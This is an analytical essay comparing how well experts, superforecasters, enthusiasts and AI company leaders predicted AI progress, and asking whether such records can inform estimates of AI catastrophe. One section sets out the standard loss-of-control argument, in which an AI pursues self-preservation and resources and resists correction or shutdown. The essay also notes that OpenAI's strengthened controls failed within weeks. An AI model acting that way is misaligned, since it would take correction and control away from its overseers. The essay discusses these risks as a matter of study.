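Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts were out of date almost as soon as the institute had collected them. In November and December 2025, the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. One reader of that report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and one more would add almost seven points. Even so, the forecast was clearly too low. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives an even higher score of 53% for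 the end of 2025.

In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The best result until then was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

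Panelists have raised their expectations slightly since 2025. The institute twice asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who started lower, moved about twice as far, as we would expect if they were learning from earlier underestimates.

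### The question about "rapid" progress

The institute misreported one of the panel's most quoted results. It had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the closest of three descriptions of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%, but the institute's 2025 report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and contrasted it with company leaders' predictions. The blogger titotal explained the error, crediting another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing it first.

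An expert's answer to that question depends on their opinion of the other panelists as well as on what they expect from AI. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another expert who thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely would give about the same answer if they expected 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 23% to choose it if it doesn't, since 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 23% is also about 26%.

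Some respondents probably answered the simpler question instead, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario included household robots able to load a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less than that had no suitable option.

The institute corrected the wording and defended asking the question this way. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panelists' votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. It also argued that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. That is mostly right, since the forecasts about jobs and benchmarks don't depend on this question. But the 23% isn't the experts' probability of rapid progress, and readers shouldn't treat it as one when comparing it with a leader's prediction.

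### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed a much larger group of scientists four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in those venues.

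The researchers' forecasts have moved towards the leaders'. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. The 56-year difference suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast, though a small difference could be defended. Company leaders might be just as sensitive to wording if asked both questions.

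The researchers have done fairly well on ordinary technical milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged that at first sight they got the overall pace "just right". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training). Systems that can complete 12-hour software tasks have probably reached both milestones already, which fits the forecast well enough.

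Mathematics was a much bigger surprise. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, so that part of a fluid begins to move infinitely fast. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled".

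If the proof holds, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. But Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. People also did some of the essential work. Quanta reports that OpenAI relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid.

Other groups had come closer, though they were answering different questions. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. On Metaculus, 230 people had answered a question from the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and by November 2025 they put the chance at 38%. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to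 publish the proof, so OpenAI's announcement alone doesn't settle it. In June 2026 the median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### People who expected fast progress

Superforecasters and most experts underestimated benchmark progress, but respondents to an online survey of AI enthusiasts came much closer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, about three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

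| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

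While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so late respondents had the advantage of knowing that the old scores were out of date. The respondents' largest error was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Epoch suggests that some ignored the trend, and that others expected companies not to publish high scores because such scores would draw attention to the danger.

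People who expected machines to surpass humans after 2030 predicted these benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't significant. Accuracy at predicting next year's test scores therefore didn't show who had better judgement about AGI, at least in this survey.

The same people did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

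The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy, and 30% for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Epoch concludes that respondents had underestimated how much models could help someone make a biological weapon. They may not have, because OpenAI first raised that rating as a precaution, but they certainly underestimated its willingness to declare a higher risk.

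The most detailed fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI begins to automate its own improvement and becomes superhuman within a few years. Todd cites the project's own assessment that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 80%, an event that the scenario placed 18 months away would take about 22 months. Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

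Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that this favourable grade depends on the wrong evidence. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with records of how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI 2027 and extrapolations from METR's results greatly overestimate how long a task AI can finish in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Still, his explanation is plausible, because benchmark designers prefer tasks with a clear right answer, and much real research has none.

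The AI Futures Project does not seem to have lengthened its timeline. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title names a year, so Naam and the project will have a clear chance to see which of them is right.

### A sceptic's record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, often makes general claims without a date or probability, so his record is no easier to score than a chief executive's. In March 2026, he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of AGI being near had been "widely off the mark". That was a fair description of forecasts whose deadlines had passed, such as Musk's for 2025, but most of the leaders' deadlines had not yet passed.

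Marcus was less successful on mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called Eric Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians "pure fantasy", which looks like a poor description given AI's results over the following months.

Marcus's criticism of what METR measures was better supported. In May 2026, he argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that METR's tasks cover only software, and that engineers' real projects can last months or years. The numbers support his point about reliability, since Claude Mythos Preview could complete 16-hour tasks 50% of the time but reached 80% only on 3-hour tasks. But his argument doesn't show that progress was slow. That 3-hour length at 80% reliability was double the previous best and had nearly reached the level that LEAP's experts expected for the end of the year.

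In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do most of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, including following the plot of a new film. The bet is a better test of Marcus's forecasting because it has a deadline and specific tasks, but neither man has won yet.

### Comparing the groups with company leaders

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has made the broadest attempt to compare company leaders with everyone else. In October 2026 he looked back over 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected it to be slower than it was. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and "only a little". Someone who heard a leader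 say something would happen in six months, and planned for it to happen in six to 18, would have done "pretty well".

Some of his evidence comes from LEAP. Most panelists expected 4% of work tasks to involve help from AI by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July.

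Todd has a stake in the result. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he was assessing a contest he had taken part in. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing chief executives' hype. A finding that the hype was nearly right therefore helps his reputation.

But he is frank about his mistakes. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, whereas it scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, less than half the score he gives for the end of 2025. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. By his count, the outcomes of three of his formal forecasts are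 within the ranges he gave, and two forecasts were much too slow.

Todd's explanation for the misses applies to other forecasters too. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Low scores tend to grow by multiples, so a score that doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% rather than rise to 12%.

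His ranking is best treated as a rough guide. Company leaders did not answer LEAP's questions, so comparing them with the panel means interpreting public statements that often include no probability. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so several underestimates are weaker evidence than they appear. And after 18 months of fast progress, anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look like a better forecaster than they are, just as people who expected too much of green technology did badly on the XPT's climate questions.

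"Only a little" is also generous to the leaders, because a six-month forecast that takes 18 months to come true is off by a factor of three. Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's range if it refers to merged code at Anthropic, but Musk's forecast of a million driverless taxis doesn't. We also can't tell from Todd's rule whether a five-year forecast would slip by one year or ten.

### Social effects are a different test

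Company leaders did relatively well in Todd's comparison partly because much of it concerned capabilities and revenue. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and asks why the job losses and economic growth have not followed. Todd and most of the forecasters he assessed had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They were right, whereas Altman has admitted he expected AI to eliminate more entry-level jobs than it did.

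Other experts also expect a slow economic response. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that they expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth. Even with rapid progress, only people from the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. Klement suspects that these insiders were partly promoting their own business, but it will take years to find out whether they were wrong.

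People who forecast technology well can be worse at forecasting institutions. In its editions from 2018 to 2024, the State of AI Report scored 75% on industry developments and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment, with half credit for partial hits. The last two categories had only four forecasts each, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The editors say their misses were mostly about timing and that they often named a specific deal that never happened.

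### No common set of questions

Company leaders are hard to rank against other forecasters mainly because they have rarely answered the same questions, with probabilities, at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, cites two forecasts about AI speeding up its own development. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's probability is much higher, but he was forecasting a different event and had nine more months of evidence. One person could hold both views, because a system might be able to build a successor without tripling the growth rate.

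Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion about AGI forecasting in general. They write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration" and recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review, with researchers directing and checking the work, but the problem is easy to confirm. Neither the XPT nor LEAP has published a set of answers from Altman, Amodei, Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg.

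Company leaders could answer each round of LEAP's questions and let the institute publish their probabilities, which would take little effort. Until they do, the table can show the direction and rough size of each group's errors but not its calibration.

| Group | Benchmarks and technical milestones | Revenue, use and social effects |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Much too low: an average probability of 9.7% for four AI results that happened | No AI results in this comparison |
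| XPT domain experts | Too low: an average of 24.6% for the same results | No AI results in this comparison |
| LEAP experts | Much too low on programming; nearly overtaken within weeks on task length | Expected little change in white-collar jobs by 2030; not yet due |
| AI Impacts' researchers | About right on ordinary milestones at first sight; decades late on a major mathematics problem if the proof holds | Not yet due |
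| 421 respondents to the 2025 survey | Close on most benchmarks; 20 points too low on Cybench | Revenue about half the true figure; public concern about three times too high |
| AI 2027 | Events at 70–90% of its speed by its authors' assessment; Naam sees a larger and growing gap in real work | Too low on revenue |
| Marcus | Too dismissive about mathematics; right that reliability lags | Few dated forecasts to score |
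| Todd | Too slow on mathematics and programming | Right that large effects on jobs and output would not come by 2026 |
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast by Todd's estimate; few probabilities to score | Altman expected more entry-level job losses by 2026; Amodei's jobs forecast is not yet due |

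## Can a record on short-term questions support a forecast of catastrophe?

As with benchmarks and jobs, company leaders and other forecasters have answered different questions about catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, while the median superforecaster in 2022 put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%. Part of this 66-fold gap exists because the two figures describe different events over different periods, but the rest is probably real disagreement. Past forecasting records can help settle that disagreement only if skill at predicting AI a year ahead carries over to predicting human extinction.

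### What the numbers refer to

Several of the best-known p(doom) figures appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to superintelligence, quotes his range of 10–25% and Bengio's 2023 estimate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero.

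In the XPT, the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. For extinction caused by AI alone, a reader's comment on the announcement gives the superforecasters' median as 0.38%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same figure. The experts' figure of 3% is less reliable because it comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries.

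| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe, not further defined | None given |
| Huang, 2026 | 0% | The world ends | 2030 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given by Axios |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
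| AI researchers, 2023 | 38% of them gave at least 10% | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | None; assumes AI that outperforms people at every task |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | About 3% | AI causes human extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 |

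Only the last three estimates are roughly comparable with one another. Hubinger's can be compared with them as a minimum, because a 10% chance of extinction within ten years implies at least a 10% chance by 2100. That minimum is more than three times the experts' figure and 26 times the superforecasters'. But Hubinger is an employee, not a company leader. Of the three company leaders in the table, only Huang gave a date.

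The 38% is the share of researchers who gave a probability of 10% or more, not a probability itself. Since that is fewer than half of them, their median answer was below 10%. Their answers were also conditional on AI that outperforms people at every task, so a researcher who doubted that such AI would ever exist could still have given a high number.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, though careful, blurs these differences when it reports that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe over a century, which by his definition includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, even if people survive.

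People's answers also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, respondents who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A staff member of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this. If it were even a thousandth as strong among superforecasters, their 0.38% estimate could be too high or too low by a large factor.

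### Why nobody can score these forecasts

Most leaders' estimates have no deadline, so they can never count as wrong while people are still around to judge them. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to credit the forecasters who thought it likely. Until then, the lowest estimate always gets the best Brier score. A forecaster who gave 0% for a year that passes safely scores better than one who gave 1%, even if 1% was the right figure.

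Survival is also weak evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of extinction between now and 2100, another gives 0.38%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first forecast implies about a 96% chance that humanity survives the next ten years, and the second implies more than 99.9%. Ten safe years would favour the second forecaster by only 1.04 to 1. Hubinger's estimate is easier to test because it covers a shorter period, but human survival to 2036 would still favour a forecast of zero over one of 10% by only 1.11 to 1.

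Forecasters of more common events can improve by comparing many predictions with outcomes. For existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The questions that matter most may take decades to settle, and those that researchers can settle soon may have little to do with extinction. They suggest looking for clusters of early warning signs, each linked to the long-run danger in a different way.

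Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, in which teams of accurate forecasters predict the median answer of another such team. The teams can find out within days how well they did, even on a question about 2100. The method rewards careful thought about what other careful people would conclude, and Karger and colleagues report that in the short run it agrees closely with ordinary accuracy scores. But if both teams share a blind spot, they can predict each other perfectly and still be wrong about AI. In the XPT, the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because members of the same forecasting community could have shared both the skill at predicting others' views and the scepticism.

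### What the XPT found

The XPT made it possible to test directly whether accurate forecasters hold particular views on long-run risk. Once 38 short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

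Forecasting skill may still be relevant to catastrophe despite this result, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants, that is at the edge of statistical significance, so the study would miss a real link about half the time. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so someone who lost points for expecting cheap hydrogen could still understand language models well.

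A larger set of similar questions might not have helped much. According to a passage quoted from the tournament's report, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same prediction for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100. Researchers need questions that worried and unworried people answer differently, and those are hard to find.

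Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, barely changed either side's views.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The results will extend the test from about three years to eight, still far short of 2100. There is little evidence on how well forecasting skill lasts over such long periods. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post on forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. It also cites an analysis in which Metaculus predictions were less accurate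 over longer periods.

### What being right about speed can show

Leaders who expected fast progress have a reasonable claim to more attention. Most arguments for AI catastrophe assume that AI will become extremely capable, and these leaders were closer to the truth about AI progress than the superforecasters were. Anyone who thought the risk was low because powerful AI was a long way off should now think the risk is higher.

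How much a higher chance of powerful AI raises the overall risk depends on how likely that AI would be to cause extinction. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 thought there was a 20% chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2100 and a 2% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived, for an overall risk of 0.4%. Raising the first figure to 90% after the progress of the past four years brings the overall risk to 1.8%, more than four times as much, but even certainty that the AI would arrive would raise it only to 2%. To reach 25%, the superforecaster would also have to accept a much higher chance of extinction if the AI arrived, and a leader's success in predicting test scores is not direct evidence for that.

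The two halves are partly linked. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2060, researchers will have less time to learn how to control it and governments will have less time to write rules. Someone who underestimated the speed of AI progress may therefore need to raise both figures.

Superforecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, which may have led them to underestimate AI progress. This method also gives a low estimate of extinction, since humanity has survived every earlier technology. If it failed on capabilities, perhaps it is failing on catastrophe too. But assuming no change worked well on the XPT's questions about unlikely events, and a method can be good at predicting rare disasters even if it is poor at predicting fast-moving technology. According to one reader's account of the XPT, the dispute about AI risk was mostly about whether to trust this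 method rather than when powerful AI would arrive.

### From capability to catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for losing control of AI in five steps. First, people fail to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Second, whatever goal the AI has, it adopts intermediate goals that help with almost any aim, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Third, it improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Fourth, people notice a problem and try to correct the AI or shut it down, and it resists. Fifth, the AI is so much more capable than people that they can't regain control.

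Small differences in the probability assigned to each step produce very different conclusions. If each of the five steps is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the combined probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 60% per step, it is 8%. Neither figure is the total risk, because there are other routes to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues also describe one that requires no rogue AI, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

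The leaders' record bears mainly on the third step, rapid self-improvement, because that is a forecast about capability. They have some experience relevant to the fourth step, but it is not reassuring, since OpenAI's strengthened controls failed within weeks. That failure is a reason to distrust a low estimate from OpenAI's leaders, but it doesn't support any particular high estimate, because OpenAI caught the problem and stopped the affected run.

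People outside the laboratories also affect whether a failure becomes a catastrophe. Governments might impose strict rules after a first serious accident, or they might be too afraid of falling behind a rival to do so. Swoboda and colleagues examine the popular argument that people will have several opportunities to intervene before any disaster. Judging that argument requires knowledge of politics and emergency management as much as of AI, and Altman has admitted that his company was "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects.

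Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, explicitly makes his forecast depend on alignment. According to Axios, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it before they have better alignment, and thinks most people could then die. A reader can accept this and still think catastrophe is unlikely, if they expect researchers to achieve better alignment first. Faster AI progress makes better alignment more urgent, but it doesn't show whether researchers will achieve it in time.

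### What a non-expert can go on

If the record can't settle the question, non-experts have to look for other evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their past records, their credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, and whether other experts agree with them.

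A novice usually can't check an expert's arguments, because they rest on claims that only specialists can assess. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats answering objections as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are. Huang's bare "0 per cent" deserves little weight by this test until he answers the argument that AI might resist correction. Amodei has written about the risks at length, which gives critics more to examine, but a practised writer would probably produce fluent essays even if he were wrong.

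Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent in a field. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Bengio's Turing Award are excellent evidence that they understand neural networks, but no institution certifies skill at forecasting extinction.

On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Interests can also influence what people sincerely believe, so the difference need not involve lying. How much to discount an AI leader's statement because of the leader's interests depends on what the leader would have said if the facts had been different.

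Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. People can check a forecast of a benchmark score in the same way, but they can't check a forecast of extinction in time to learn whom to trust.

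### When more signatures add little

The hundreds of signatures on the May 2023 statement on extinction may be weaker evidence than they seem. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

The same point holds for followers who copy only some of the time. Suppose X and Y both say that a danger is real. How much Y adds depends on this ratio:

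P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the danger is real) / P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the danger is not real).

Y's agreement with X is evidence only if Y would sometimes have noticed X's mistake. If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger is 5% likely to be real, and the first person to sign a warning about it is twice as likely to sign if the danger is real as if it is not. That signature would raise the reader's estimate to about 9.5%. A second signer who judges independently and just as well would raise it to about 17%. A second signer who follows the first 80% of the time if the danger is real, and 70% of the time if it is not, would raise it only to about 11%.

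The signatories of the 2023 statement formed their views only partly independently. Altman and Amodei had worked together at OpenAI, and many people who worry about AI have read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The XPT's experts had similar connections. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. But scientists have reasons to look for flaws in one another's arguments, and a signature is stronger evidence from someone who tried to refute the case for risk than from someone who signed because colleagues had.

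Some philosophers think Goldman goes too far. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's proof is not true in general. One reason to take the objection seriously is that people choose whom to follow. If a good judge of scientists decides to trust Bengio, that choice is some evidence about Bengio, even if the judge knows nothing about AI.

It can be hard to tell whether people agree because they have learned something or because they belong to the same group. In Field's survey, the AI experts least familiar with ideas about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps people who study the arguments discover a real danger, or perhaps only people who already find the danger plausible study them. The worried experts deserve more weight than the rest only if the first explanation is right.

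### Experts outside their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found it didn't work. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills.

Ballantyne is especially interested in "hybridized questions", which require evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, requires geology, climate science and the study of fossils. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question. A machine-learning expert may know how models acquire unwanted goals, but the answer also depends on computer security, biology, economics and international politics.

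Ballantyne considers three defences for such an expert, who could claim that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, that evidence from their own field is conclusive, or that their skills transfer. The first two are unavailable to an AI leader, since politics is relevant and nobody has conclusive evidence about control of superintelligence. Ballantyne answers the third, which is more tempting for people who have succeeded at several difficult things, with research in which people often failed to use a skill in a new setting. For example, Brazilian children could do sums while selling goods in the street but not with pencil and paper at school. He compares the trespassing expert to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz. We can test the pianist's claim by hearing them play, but we can't test an AI leader's claim in the same way because none has a record of forecasting how governments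 respond to dangerous technology.

Levy and Varley reply in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose. They add that an outsider must also know when to defer and to whom. A leader who relied on security specialists and political scientists for the parts of a forecast in their fields would meet this standard better than one who relied on intuition alone. Mikkel Gerken, whose work Satta discusses in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), recommends that experts speaking outside their field qualify what they say if listeners are likely to take it as expert testimony. Few news reports of a p(doom) include such a qualification.

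Ballantyne's argument gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' figure, because most superforecasters are outsiders in machine learning. Everyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe has to judge some matters outside their own field, so they should all be less sure of their numbers. That applies to Huang's estimate of zero at least as much as to Amodei's 25%.

### Combining a leader's estimate with one's own

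A reader who gives a leader's opinion some weight can calculate its effect. A common method uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the leader receives weight *w*, then

pooled log-odds = (1 − *w*) × reader's log-odds + *w* × leader's log-odds.

A reader who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and a leader who puts it at 25% has log-odds of −1.10. If the reader gives the leader's forecast a weight of 0.2, the combined log-odds are 0.8 × (−2.94) + 0.2 × (−1.10) = −2.58, or a probability of about 7%. With equal weights, they are −2.02, or about 12%.

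The table compares this with a hypothetical leader who puts the risk at 0.1%. Huang's estimate of zero can't go into the formula as it stands because its log-odds are minus infinity. Giving it any weight at all would make the result zero, whatever anyone else thought.

| Weight on the leader | Leader says 25% | Leader says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.7% |
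| 0.8 | 19% | 0.2% |

The reassuring leader has a larger effect because 0.1% is much further from 5% in log-odds than 25% is. Listening only to alarming leaders, or only to reassuring ones, would therefore give a misleading result.

A leader's prediction should get more weight if the leader has accurately forecast whether safeguards would hold, or has shared test results that outsiders hadn't seen. It should get less if the leader would probably have said the same thing whatever the facts were, or if the reader's own 5% already reflects the leader's arguments, because pooling the two estimates would then count those arguments twice. Accurately forecasting benchmark scores justifies a small increase at most, since the reader can already allow for faster progress in their own estimate.

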